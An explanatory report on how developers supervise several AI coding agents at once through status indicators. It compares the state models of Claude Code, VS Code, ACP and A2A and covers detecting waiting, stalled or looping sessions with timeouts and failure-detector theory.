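# Monitoring several AI agents at once: status indicators and how users notice errors

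## What a person supervising several agents has to notice

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools (programs that read files, run commands or operate a web browser), with little or no input from its user between steps. Because an agent can work alone for minutes or hours, people have begun to run several at once. They keep track of the agents through status indicators, which are short signals such as a word, colour, icon or sound that show whether an agent is working, needs an answer, has failed or has finished. The user has to notice when an agent needs attention and also find the mistakes that no indicator shows.

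Software developers were early to supervise several agents at once, and most of the evidence comes from them. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (code changes proposed for review) that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 projects. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request, with the overlap concentrated in 40.2% of the projects. These figures don't directly measure how many people supervise several agents, since a pull request stays open after the agent has stopped and several people may share a project.

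### Three sessions on one screen

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent: one to add a feature to the visible part of a website, one to fix a server-side bug, and one to write tests. A session is one agent's continuous run on one task, with its own history. Suppose that later the feature session has finished, the bug session has stopped to ask a question, and the test session is still working.

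An agent session runs as a loop. The model sends requests, known as tool calls, to the software around it, and each pass through the loop is a turn. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a short example that starts with a request to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the software runs the tests and returns three failures. In the second, the model requests the contents of the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence and makes no more tool calls, which ends the loop. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls.

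"Turn" also has a wider meaning. Cosine's *Common Terms*, a glossary for another coding agent, defines it as the whole run from the user's message until the program is ready for the next one. Anyone reading a status signal needs to know which meaning applies. An agent usually keeps working after a turn ends in the narrow sense, but after a turn ends in the wider sense, it does nothing until someone sends another message.

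An agent's trace records its stated reasoning, its tool calls, their results and, for agents that use a browser, screenshots. Traces are too long for anyone to read three of them as they scroll past. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task, which would take a typical adult, reading 238 words a minute, about thirteen minutes to read. *Codified Context* (2026) covers 283 sessions of work on one complex codebase, in which people wrote 2,801 prompts and the agents took 16,522 turns, or about ten prompts and 58 turns per session.

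So the user reads a summary, such as Anthropic's "agent view", a screen that lists Claude Code sessions in rows grouped under headings. The bug session would appear under "Needs input", the test session under "Working" and the feature session under "Completed". "Completed" means that the agent has ended its work, whether or not the work is right, and the heading also includes sessions that failed or that somebody stopped.

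### How developers keep watch now

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers for an hour each in mid-June 2026, and asked them to share their screens and walk through a real project. Ten of the 14 had run parallel sessions more than 30 times. The developers estimated that they did 45.3% of their coding with several sessions at once, 48.6% with a single session and the rest without AI. Eight said they typically ran three sessions at a time, and most ran two to four. The most each had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, though one developer also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

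The developers started extra sessions mainly to fill the time they would otherwise have spent waiting for the first, but supervising them then took up that time. One developer who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

Their screens were improvised. Ten of the 14 arranged things so that one glance could reach every session:

- Five split the main screen into two to four windows, which made the text small enough that they easily missed detail.
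- Three kept one session large beside a code editor and the others in side panels.
- Two stacked terminal windows (plain text windows for typing commands) and watched the little spinner in each tab.

The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Whatever the layout, people often missed an update when they turned away from an agent, even briefly.

In *Running 9 AI Coding Agents at Once*, a developer who writes as forketyfork describes having the same trouble. The developer would start an agent, forget it, and discover at the end of the day that it had been waiting hours for approval. Four sessions in four terminal tabs all look alike, because a terminal displays the same prompt after a success, a failure or a question. Desktop notifications and a second monitor did not solve the problem.

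Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers at work and asked them to draw how they supervised their agents. The developers drew waiting as a separate stage from monitoring, and while they waited they planned the next task, looked after another agent or watched YouTube. Running several agents is worthwhile because developers can look away, so looking away is not always careless, and a status signal has to reach someone whose attention is elsewhere.

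Four events made the developers in the ParallelPilot interviews step in:

- completion, which freed them to move that session to its next task;
- a request for clarification;
- an error;
- an unexpected delay, such as a deployment that should take two or three minutes and has passed ten.

Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but they were also the events the developers most often missed. "When I come across [an]other session it's stuck there", one said. The interviews give no count of misses, and people can only recall the ones they later discovered. In a survey of 16 other developers, most of them newer to parallel work, 11 also said they had missed status changes, and ten were unsure when to intervene. Both groups worked for the organisation that ran the study, and half of the 14 interviewees were research interns, so the numbers describe keen early users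 at one company.

Long and colleagues drew five practices from the interviews and later built a dashboard around them. Planning means dividing the work and deciding in advance which session needs the closest attention. Isolating means keeping agents out of each other's files, which 11 of the 14 participants did by splitting up the code or the tasks. One participant who let the work overlap spent longer reconciling the results than doing the jobs in sequence would have taken. Logging means writing down what each session was asked and what it decided. Seven participants kept text files for this, and one who had lost track could not remember or find the instructions given in the first window. Observing is what the improvised screens are for, and triage means deciding which session to go to now. Planning and isolating happen largely before the agents start, and they reduce how much the supervisor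 has to notice later. Only observing and triage depend directly on status indicators.

### Errors with a signal and errors without one

All four of those events concern a session's progress. None of them is an error in the work, because such an error produces no signal to prompt anyone to step in.

A visible failure is an error that produces a signal the user can see, such as a failed test or a red status. A silent error is one that no status indicator or automatic check reveals. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built both kinds into a programming experiment. One silent error was billing code that ignored refunds and still passed its checks.

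*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses "silent failure" more broadly, for any failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The signal may have existed but got lost on the way. In one case from Wu's own assistant system, an error page ended up in stored data, and a language model later in the process turned it into a confident report on a "platform crisis" that had not happened. A lost signal and an absent one look the same to the user, but they need different repairs. Better reporting can prevent a signal from getting lost, while an error that never produced one requires somebody to check the work.

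A stalled session appears to be working but has stopped making progress. In the online discussions that Park and colleagues also analysed, one developer had set up "monitors for when my agents get hung or stuck in place". A stalled session can look identical to one on a slow step, and elapsed time is often the only clue.

Attempts to flag such problems can fail in two ways. A miss is a real problem that the detector did not flag or the user did not notice, and a false alarm is an alert about a session that has no problem. forketyfork got false alarms from Google's Gemini agent, which sent its "finished" notification after every step instead of once at the end.

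The terms "hit" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies them to people who check a language model's recommendations, where a hit is rejecting a flawed recommendation and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the checker can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the checker wants before rejecting one. A checker who rejects everything catches every flawed recommendation but shows no sensitivity, because they reject the sound ones just as often.

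Where the criterion ought to sit depends on how common errors are and on what each outcome is worth. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{no error})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct acceptance}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

V is the value of a right decision and C is the cost of a wrong one. The threshold β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the work contains an error than if it is correct before the user should reject it. If one finished session in ten contains an error, the first fraction is 9. If the stakes are equal on both sides, the second fraction is 1, so the user should reject only when the evidence is at least nine times likelier under an error. If the denominator of the second fraction is instead nine times its numerator,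 the threshold falls to 1, and any evidence that leans towards an error is enough to reject.

### From error to action

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what human oversight of an AI system requires: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, the overseer is able to act, and some workable action exists. When a person follows agents through a status display, software sits between the error and the person, so making the information available takes several steps. The full process then has six steps, and each can fail.

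1. The error leaves a sign, unless the wrong work looks just like right work, as the billing code did to its checks.
2. The system detects the sign, unless the software has no means of picking it up: when forketyfork wrote, OpenAI's Codex agent sent no notification when it wanted permission.
3. The display shows it, unless it stays buried in a long log or behind a tab that looks like every other tab.
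4. The user sees it, unless he or she is busy with another session or away from the desk.
5. The user understands it, unless its meaning fails to register, as happened to some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, whose own tests had exposed the fault.
6. The user acts, unless he or she lacks the authority, the skill or the time, or the action comes too late to help.

The user catches an error only if every link holds, so the losses multiply. As an illustration, if each of the six links held nine times in ten, given that the ones before it had held, the catch rate (the share of real errors the user finds before accepting the work) would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. Almost half the errors would get through even though no single part of the system was terrible. A better screen can also only do so much. If half of all errors leave no sign, a perfectly attentive user with a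 flawless display would still catch at most half through its signals. Noticing doesn't guarantee a good response either. In the trial of the ParallelPilot dashboard, developers reported noticing far more reliably when agents needed them, but their sense of control did not improve significantly.

A user can also find errors by opening the work and looking at it without any prompt. In Wu's system, people looking at the output found roughly 70% of the silent failures. This share is partly due to how Wu chose the cases, since each of the 22 incidents had to include a period when all the automatic indicators stayed green. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot catch agents' errors reliably, and that people need to supervise agents while they are running. The delays in Wu's incidents give this some support, as the failures went unnoticed for 13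 hours to 60 days.

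## Choosing which states to show

A status word helps only if the user knows what to do on reading it. To define a state, a designer therefore has to specify when a session enters it, which states can follow it, and what the user should do in the meantime. Two conditions that call for different responses need different words, while two that call for the same response can usually share one. On that basis, a small set for one session might be:

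- Working: the agent is calling tools or writing a response, and the user can leave it alone. Any of the other states can follow.
- Needs input: the agent can't go on until the user answers a question or gives permission. After the answer, the session normally returns to working.
- Completed: the agent has ended its work, and the user has to check it.
- Failed: an error has ended the run, and the user has to find the cause before trying again.
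- Stopped: the user or the surrounding software has ended the run, and the user has to decide whether to resume it.

Products differ on whether a task can restart after it ends. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets one agent hand a task to another, a task that has ended cannot restart, and any follow-up becomes a new task (A2A Project, *Life of a Task*). If a user receives a picture of a sailboat and then asks for the boat to be red, the recolouring is a second task and the first stays completed. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a program gets a named error if it tries to cancel a finished task or send it another message.

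When a user replies to a finished Claude Code session, the session continues from where it left off, so "Completed" describes only the latest piece of work and can change back to "Working".

### Four sets in current use

Claude Code's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* lists six states: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed and stopped. An agent "needs input" when it is waiting for an answer to a question, a permission decision or anything else that only the user can supply, such as approval to reach a particular network address.

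The Agents window in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also lists parallel sessions. *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) describes the separate process that keeps these sessions going after the user closes the editor window. The process communicates with the window through the Agent Host Protocol, and adapters translate Copilot, Claude and Codex sessions into the protocol's common model (VS Code, *Agent Host architecture*). That model has four activity states (Microsoft, *State Model*), so a Claude session has four possible states in VS Code, compared with six in agent view. The state names may change, because the protocol is a draft and Microsoft expects breaking changes (*Specification Overview*).

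The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) is a standard for messages between an agent and the program through which a person uses it. ACP's *Prompt Lifecycle* separates an agent's state from the reason it stopped. An agent that has finished and one that has run out of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) are both "idle", but with different stop reasons. Later additions to ACP include a stop reason for errors and an "unknown" state for when the agent's software can no longer observe what a session is doing.

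Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine task states for A2A. They include "submitted", for a task that the agent has acknowledged, and another for a task that can't proceed until someone authenticates.

The table matches the four sets by situation. The VS Code column uses the protocol's names, which the window may word differently.

| Situation | Claude Code agent view | VS Code Agents window | Agent Client Protocol, version 2 | A2A, version 1.0 |
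|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Working | InProgress | running | Working |
| Waiting for the user | Needs input | InputNeeded | requires_action | Input required, or auth required |
| Ready for another message | Idle | Idle | idle | None |
| Ended normally | Completed | Idle | idle, with end_turn | Completed |
| Ended with an error | Failed | Error | idle, with error | Failed |
| Ended by the user | Stopped | Idle | idle, with cancelled | Canceled |
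| Agent declined the task | None of its own | None of its own | idle, with refusal | Rejected |
| Reached a limit | None of its own | None of its own | idle, with max_tokens or max_turn_requests | None of its own |
| Activity not known | None | None | unknown | Unspecified |

Two sets of states can have matching words but apply them differently. Suppose an agent has two jobs under way, and one needs permission while the other continues. In Microsoft's protocol, a single open request changes the session to InputNeeded. In ACP, the session stays at "running" until nothing can progress without the user, and the display has to show the request separately.

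Microsoft's rule gets the user involved sooner. ACP's rule shows more accurately whether work has stopped, but if the display shows only the state, the user sees "running" and has no reason to look for a request. Someone watching several sessions needs to know which ones require their input more than whether other parts of a job are still running, so a display built on ACP should mark open requests separately.

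A VS Code session can also contain several chats, each with its own history. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Session Channel*, the status of the whole session changes when one chat needs input or has an error. The rules don't specify which status the session shows when one chat needs input and another has an error.

The protocol stores these states as numbers, with InProgress as 8 and InputNeeded as 24 (8 + 16). If a developer's own dashboard checks only whether the 8 bit is set, it will count a session that is waiting for an answer as busy.

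### Four questions behind one word

A user who looks at a status may want to know any of four things:

1. Is the process alive?
2. Is the agent acting or waiting?
3. Did the run end normally?
4. Is the result right?

A one-word status has to leave something out, because whether an agent's process is running, whether its work is finished, and whether its result is correct can vary independently. A running process may have nothing to do, one that is no longer running may have finished its work hours ago, and a run that ended normally may have produced the wrong result.

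| Question | Claude Code agent view | VS Code Agents window | ACP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the process alive? | Yes, through the icon's shape | Not in the session status | No | No |
| Is the agent acting or waiting? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the run end normally? | Yes | Partly: the status shows errors, but not cancellations | Yes, if the agent supplies a stop reason | Yes |
| Is the result right? | No | No | No | No |

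In Claude Code, the colour and animation of a session's icon show its state, and the icon's shape shows whether the process is running, has exited, or is sleeping between rounds of a repeating job. An exited process is usually harmless. If nobody has a finished session open for about an hour, Claude Code ends its process to free memory and restarts it when the user replies.

After the computer is switched off, a session that was waiting for an answer still appears under "Needs input". Any other session that was running appears as failed if it last made progress within 48 hours, and as stopped if it last did so earlier. "Failed" can therefore mean only that somebody shut down the machine. A user who thinks it means the agent's work went wrong may discard a session that would have resumed after one message.

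In ACP, an agent whose process has died can't send a message to report it, so the program on the user's side has to detect this. If the program only repeats the last state it received, the session will show "running" indefinitely.

For the third question, ACP recommends a stop reason but requires one only for cancellations. Without a stop reason, a display can show that work has ended but not how. In the VS Code protocol, each turn (one user message and the whole response to it) ends as complete, cancelled or error. Only an error changes the session's status, so a session is Idle whether its last turn finished or the user cancelled it.

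None of the four shows whether the work is correct, although the wording can suggest otherwise. Claude Code and Google Cloud both define "completed" as having finished successfully. In A2A, the agent sends the status update itself, so "completed" is the agent's own report of success. *Life of a Task* leaves it to the client, the program or person that requested the work, to decide what result is acceptable. VS Code's *Use the Agents window* says directly that "a completed response isn't proof that the task is correct."

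Agent view comes closest to showing whether a session's code works when the session produces a pull request. It adds the pull request's number to the session's row, with a colour that shows whether automatic checks have passed. But the heading "Ready for review" also includes pull requests whose checks have failed, so users can't tell from the heading alone whether the code works.

*Session List Redesign*, GitLab's design plan for its own list of agent sessions, starts from the same problem, that finished sessions look identical whether or not anything has verified them. GitLab proposes to divide finished sessions into "done and verified" and "done and still needs a look", and to show what did the verifying. Showing this matters most, because even the faulty billing code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed its checks and could have been labeled "verified". A label such as "passed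 12 tests" at least lets the user ask what the tests covered.

### Cases the labels describe badly

Suppose an agent starts a long test run, reports that it is under way and ends its turn. ACP separates the agent's active response, which it calls foreground work, from jobs that run independently in the background. When the foreground work ends, the agent must report "idle" even though the tests are still running. The user may think the tests have finished, or close the session and stop them halfway.

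ACP now lets the agent attach a list of background jobs to its state. An empty list means that nothing is running, while a missing list means only that the agent hasn't reported any jobs. If a display treats a missing list as empty, users could again assume that nothing is running when a job still is. When the agent does list a running job, the display can show "idle, 1 job running" and warn users before they close the session.

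The other products define their states differently. VS Code's Idle also fits this session, because it means that no turn is active and no request is open. Claude Code counts a running subagent (a helper agent that the session started) or monitor as work in progress, but its definition does not mention ordinary background commands, so whether the row still shows "Working" may depend on how the agent launched the tests. In A2A, the agent can keep the task at "working" until the results arrive. If it reports "completed" before then and the tests fail, the repair needs a new task, and the old one stays completed.

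**Idle or completed.** In Claude Code, "idle" means that a session has nothing to do and is ready for a prompt, and "completed" means that it has finished a task. ACP and the VS Code protocol use "idle" for both. An ACP session is idle before it receives its first prompt, and it is idle again when it is waiting after an hour of work. The user may mistake a session that has finished its work for one that hasn't started, and leave the work unreviewed.

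VS Code's protocol reduces the confusion with a separate flag that shows whether the user has viewed the session since it last changed. An idle session without that flag probably has something new to look at. But opening a session for two seconds sets the flag, even if the user hasn't checked the agent's work.

The Agents window also has a "Done" label, which users normally apply themselves to move a session off the active list. They can also set VS Code to apply it automatically to inactive sessions whose pull requests have merged. A colleague could easily read "Done" as a judgement on the work, when it may mean only that someone moved the session off the active list.

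None of the four sets has a state for partly finished work. Suppose a user asks for changes to five web pages, and the agent changes three and ends with a note about the other two. Agent view could show "Completed" and ACP could show "idle" with the normal stop reason, and the user may assume that all five pages are ready.

If an error interrupts the agent after the third page, the label "failed" can lead the user to make the opposite mistake, which is to assume that nothing is worth keeping and run the whole task again. But in ACP a failure doesn't undo what the agent's tools have already done, and sending the same request again can repeat those actions, which is a nuisance for page edits and worse for a payment. A2A stores a task's outputs separately from its state, so a failed task can still have usable outputs. A row that reads "failed, 3 of 5 pages changed" prevents both mistakes, if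 the software can count the changed pages reliably.

An agent may refuse a task because its rules forbid the task or because it lacks the means to do it. ACP reports this as "idle" with the stop reason "refusal", and A2A reports it as "rejected". In VS Code's protocol, an agent that declines in an ordinary response has completed its turn, so the session becomes Idle. The user could then think there is work to review when the agent has done none.

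A2A's "rejected" label has a different weakness, because it covers both an agent that can't proceed and one that won't, and it can apply at the start or after some work. A user who assumes the agent objected to the request may reword it when the agent needed access to a file. The reason has to appear in the message that accompanies the state.

An agent may stop because it has reached a **usage limit**. ACP has one stop reason for reaching the maximum number of tokens and another for making too many model requests during one piece of work. The agent reports either one along with "idle", so a display that omits the stop reason makes an interrupted run look finished. Neither reason exactly describes a subscription that has run out, which an agent might report as an error instead.

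Claude Code has no state for a usage limit, so a session that reaches one has to appear under one of the six existing states. If a display shows "failed", the user may think the task was too hard and rewrite the instructions, although the same instructions would work once the limit resets. "Completed" would be worse, since the user might accept half-finished code. Parallel sessions make these mistakes more likely because they draw on the same subscription, so several can reach the limit together. A label such as "stopped: usage limit, resets at 15:00" would let the user leave the instructions alone and come back later.

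## Detecting that an agent is waiting, stalled or failed

A display can show "needs input" or "failed" only after software detects that the session is in that state. The software can use events from the agent program, the operating system's process record, the text on the terminal screen, a language model's reading of the logs, or the agent's own account of its work. A permission request is usually easy to detect because the program has to output the question somewhere. A stall is much harder to detect because the only evidence is that nothing has arrived.

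### Where status data comes from

Claude Code can run user-defined commands, called hooks, when certain events happen. One event fires when Claude is waiting for input or permission, and Anthropic's guide to hooks uses it for desktop notifications. Other events mark how the work ended. brewpirate's *Hooks Overview*, an independent guide, lists "Stop" for when Claude finishes responding, "StopFailure" for when a failed request to the model ends the turn, and "SessionEnd" for when the session terminates or times out. A dashboard that receives these events can update that agent's row immediately.

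A "Stop" event doesn't distinguish a finished job from a question. The agent's last message could have been "All done" or "Which database should I use?", and software has to read the message to tell which. If an event never arrives, the display keeps showing the old state. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) requires an agent to report "running" when work starts and "idle" when it is ready for another prompt, but only recommends that it report "requires_action" while it waits for the user. An agent can therefore follow the protocol and still be shown as "running" while it waits for an answer.

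The operating system can show whether an agent's process exists, even if the agent crashed too suddenly to send anything, but it shows much less about a live agent. The developer of a small monitoring tool gave up on process checks because a text-based agent holds the terminal in the same way whether or not it is fetching a response from the model, according to the tool's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *tmux-overmind*.

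When a process ends, it returns an exit code, which by convention is 0 for success and any other number for failure. The programmer decides which events count as failures. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the exit code from 1 to 0 for cases where the server turns away a runner (a program that hosts sessions on a customer's own machines) because it is no longer needed. A monitor that counts non-zero codes would have recorded this event as a failure before the update and a success after it. Some processes end without any explanation. When a Claude Code session does this while starting up on a machine that is short of memory, its row shows "possibly low memory", which the documentation describes as a hypothesis.

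agenmux reads the screen instead. It works with tmux, a program that divides a terminal into panes, and identifies the agent in each pane from the processes running there. It then infers the agent's state from the visible text and the pane's title. Nothing has to run inside the agent, so one tool can cover six different agents, and a user can add another with a short configuration file. The weakness is that the agent's developer can change the screen at any time. Version 0.5.1 of agenmux, from September 2026, had to add the activity line that Claude Code 2.1 displays, because panes were switching to idle in the middle of a task.

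A tool that reads an agent's terminal screen also needs a default status for when it recognises nothing. tmux-overmind labels an agent as waiting unless it finds positive evidence of work, such as a spinner in the pane's title. If the screen layout changes, the tool may label working agents as waiting, and the user will check sessions that are fine. Defaulting to "running" would be worse for someone who relies on the label to decide where to look, because they would miss agents that had asked a question.

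Long and colleagues' dashboard, ParallelPilot, uses a language model to check an agent's raw logs for prolonged inactivity, errors, requests for input and completion messages. Any of the first three makes the session's card glow and blink, with a one-line explanation. A completion message instead prompts the developer to check the result. A background process reads the agent's session database every two seconds, and the dashboard refreshes from the saved records about every 2.5 seconds, so a new event can take about 4.5 seconds to reach the dashboard, plus the model's processing time.

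A model can recognise a question however the agent words it, which fixed rules can't. But the model can misread a log, and it can't find something the log doesn't contain. The ParallelPilot trial compared working with the whole dashboard to working without it, so the results don't show how much the flags themselves helped.

Claude Code also uses a small model to write the one-line summary in each row. During a long turn, the model rewrites the summary only every few minutes. Between rewrites, Claude Code updates the row from the session's output, at most once every 15 seconds.

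An agent can report things that are hard to infer from outside, such as a conflict between two parts of its instructions. ACP lets agents send a plan in which each entry has a status, and a user can ask a Claude Code session to write its progress to a file. But an agent that has stopped running can't report that it has stopped, and one that has misunderstood the task will report progress on the wrong thing.

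The table shows what each source can detect in four situations. "Hung" means the process is alive but waiting for something that will never come.

| Source | Waiting for the user | Process has died | Hung | Repeating itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events from the program | Yes, if it sends the event | Only if other software reports it | Only as silence | By comparing tool calls |
| Process and exit code | No | Yes | No | No |
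| Terminal screen | Usually, until the layout changes | Usually | Rarely, since a spinner may keep turning | Rarely |
| Model reading the logs | Usually | Only as silence | Only as silence | Sometimes |
| Agent's own report | Yes, if it asks | No | No | Rarely |

### Why silence is ambiguous

Six minutes of silence can mean that a model is still reasoning or that its connection has dropped. Software usually handles this with a timeout, which limits how long it waits before treating the silence as a failure.

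Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code shows how hard the limit is to set. On 10 April 2026, Anthropic fixed a five-minute limit on requests that had been cutting off slow systems, including models running on the user's own computer and models doing long reasoning. Three days later, it added a limit that applies only when no data arrives for five minutes. Before that, a stalled connection could leave a session hanging indefinitely. A timer that restarts whenever data arrives is much less likely to cut off slow work than one that times the whole request.

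A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. It makes an agent's silence easier to interpret. If a heartbeat should arrive every ten seconds, a minute without one is good evidence of a crash, even during an hour-long test run.

But the heartbeat may come from a part of the program separate from the work. Anthropic's *Changelog* describes cloud sessions that hung indefinitely because a tool server's reply was lost while the session was connecting to it. Anthropic's fix was to mark only that server as failed after 70 seconds. A separate heartbeat could have continued throughout the hang, so a monitor needs to track the time since the last heartbeat and, separately, the time since the last sign of progress, such as a new tool result. The time limit for heartbeats can be short, but the limit for progress has to allow for the longest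 normal step.

A monitoring tool can also mistake a laptop's sleep for a stall. If a user closes the lid overnight, every session appears in the morning to have made no progress for eight hours. Matins (2026) reprints release notes from May 2026 that mention a "storm" of false stall detections after a computer had slept. Claude Code now reconnects to sessions when the computer wakes and doesn't count the gap as idle time.

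Some sessions do break during sleep, though, so ignoring the gap isn't enough. Anthropic also had to fix background sessions that silently stopped mid-turn after the computer woke up. A safer design would count only the time the computer was awake and request a fresh response from every session when the computer wakes.

### What a timeout can guarantee

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for groups of computers that have to agree on something. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement when even one computer may crash. This is because the other computers can't tell a crashed computer from a very slow one.

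Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked what was possible with a failure detector that sometimes makes mistakes. They described detectors by two properties:

- Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed.
- Accuracy limits how often the detector suspects processes that haven't crashed.

Neither property is useful alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting everything or accurate by suspecting nothing. Chandra and Toueg also defined a weaker form of accuracy, which permits false suspicions as long as they eventually stop. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, a detector can achieve this by lengthening its timeout after each false suspicion.

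Any timeout will eventually flag a session that has gone silent for good, but the warning may come too late to be useful. A shorter timeout warns the user sooner but also flags more sessions that are still working, so the practical question is how many false alarms the user must accept for a faster warning.

Suppose that step times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most steps are fairly short and a few are very long. The median is 3 minutes, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6, and the agents take 200 steps a day between them. That is about 12 hours of agent work, or four hours each for three sessions. The chance that a healthy step lasts longer than a timeout of T minutes is:

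$$P(\text{step} > T) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(T/3)}{0.6}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With a timeout of about 12 minutes, the fraction in brackets is 2.33, so 1% of healthy steps last longer than the timeout. At 200 steps a day, that produces two false stalls a day.

The last column of the table assumes that two steps a day really do stall.

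| Timeout | False stalls a day | Delay before a real stall shows | Share of stall alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 minutes | 10 | 8 minutes | 17% |
| About 12 minutes | 2 | 12 minutes | 50% |
| About 19 minutes | 0.2 | 19 minutes | 91% |

The timeout is measured from the agent's last sign of progress. Raising it from 8 minutes to 19 removes 98% of the false stalls but adds 11 minutes to each real one, or 22 minutes of lost agent time a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble each false alarm causes the user. With the 8-minute timeout, half of the false stalls would end within another two minutes.

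An accrual detector doesn't have to settle on one timeout. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a detector that outputs a level of suspicion, which rises as the silence continues:

$$\varphi(t) = -\log_{10} P(\text{normal gap} > t)$$

In the example, φ is 1.3 after 8 minutes, 2 after 12 and 3 after 19. A display could change a row's colour at 1.3 and make a sound only at 3. A φ of 2 means that 1% of healthy steps last this long, not that the agent has a 99% chance of being stalled. In the table, only half of the alerts at that level are real.

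The calculation depends on an accurate record of normal step times. Reading a file takes seconds and running a full set of tests may take half an hour, so each kind of step needs its own distribution. Long timeouts are also hard to check, because a healthy step of more than 19 minutes occurs only about once in five days, and collecting enough of them would take months. The sessions also aren't independent. When the model provider is overloaded, they all slow down together, which causes a cluster of false stalls.

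### Agents that are busy but stuck

An agent that runs the same failing test forty times won't trigger any of these timeouts, because each step takes a normal amount of time. The release notes for OpenClaw, another agent program, list a fix for sessions "trapped in repeated model retries".

The simplest way to detect an agent stuck in a loop is to compare its tool calls. Software can record the name, inputs and result of each call, and flag a session when the same combination appears, say, five times in the last twenty calls. This would also flag an agent that checks every minute whether a deployment has finished, so deliberate waiting needs a separate limit.

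An agent can also get stuck in a longer loop, in which it edits a file, runs the tests, undoes the edit and runs the tests again. Comparing the project's files with earlier versions would catch this, since the files keep returning to the same state.

Neither check works if the agent tries a slightly different fix each time and none of them helps. To catch this, the software needs to compare the session's spending with some measure of progress, such as the number of failing tests or completed plan entries. ACP lets agents report their cumulative cost, so a display could flag a session that has spent five dollars since its plan last changed. A language model reading the log might also detect the pattern if its instructions cover it. ParallelPilot's four categories don't include repetition, so a looping agent could keep showing as "running" unless its errors triggered a flag.

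A limit on total steps or cost will stop any endless loop, but it may take hours to do so and will sometimes stop a long job that was going well.

The software that restarts agents can itself get stuck in a restart loop. Anthropic fixed a fault on Linux in which the background service killed itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds. A display that showed only whether a process was running would make each new process look healthy. A count of recent restarts would have exposed the problem quickly.

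### When an indicator shows the command

In March 1979, a control room light at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant misled the operators about a valve. According to *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and should have closed about ten seconds later. The light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. In fact it had stuck open. It drained cooling water for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor core was badly damaged.

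The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. But the light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, so it couldn't reveal whether the valve had stuck open again.

The operators could also see that the pipe leading from the valve was hotter than 200°F, which indicated an open valve according to the plant's procedures. They discounted the reading because a leak had been keeping the pipe hot for some time, and because they expected it to take a while to cool after the valve had opened.

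Agent software can make the same substitution. When a user cancels a session, ACP recommends that the program on the user's side mark all unfinished tool calls as cancelled as soon as it sends the request. The agent may not have received the request by then, and a command it started may still be changing files. The agent confirms the cancellation later by reporting "idle" with the reason "cancelled", which it is allowed to do only after the work has ended. Until then, an accurate label would be "stopping".

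Claude Code has had a similar fault. The command to stop a session could be silently undone if the background service was restarting the session at the same moment. If a user starts a background session with the name of a helper agent that doesn't exist, Claude Code prints a warning but still reports that the session is in the background, although the session exits immediately with an error.

### Status bugs in Claude Code

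Anthropic's detailed release notes show how status displays go wrong in practice. The notes don't include how many people each fault affected, and competitors may have just as many faults but describe fewer of them.

Many of the bugs left an old status on the screen after the situation had changed:

- Background agents that Claude had resumed by sending them a message still appeared as "failed" or "completed", and web and mobile panels showed tasks as "Running" when they no longer were (Anthropic fixed both in one release).
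- Some sessions showed "Working" forever, after the user moved them to the background when they had nothing left to do, as Anthropic reported.
- Shell commands stayed under "Working" after they had finished, according to the notes reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.144*.

An outdated "failed" or "completed" status can make a user overlook an agent that is still working, while an outdated "Running" or "Working" status can make a user wait for work that has already ended.

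Another bug could switch an agent's row from "needs input" back to "working" if the agent's turn contained no readable text. The agent was still waiting, but someone supervising several sessions now had a reason to ignore it. In cloud sessions, a tool server's request for the user to fill in a form could be cancelled without the user seeing it, until Anthropic added a card for such requests in October 2026.

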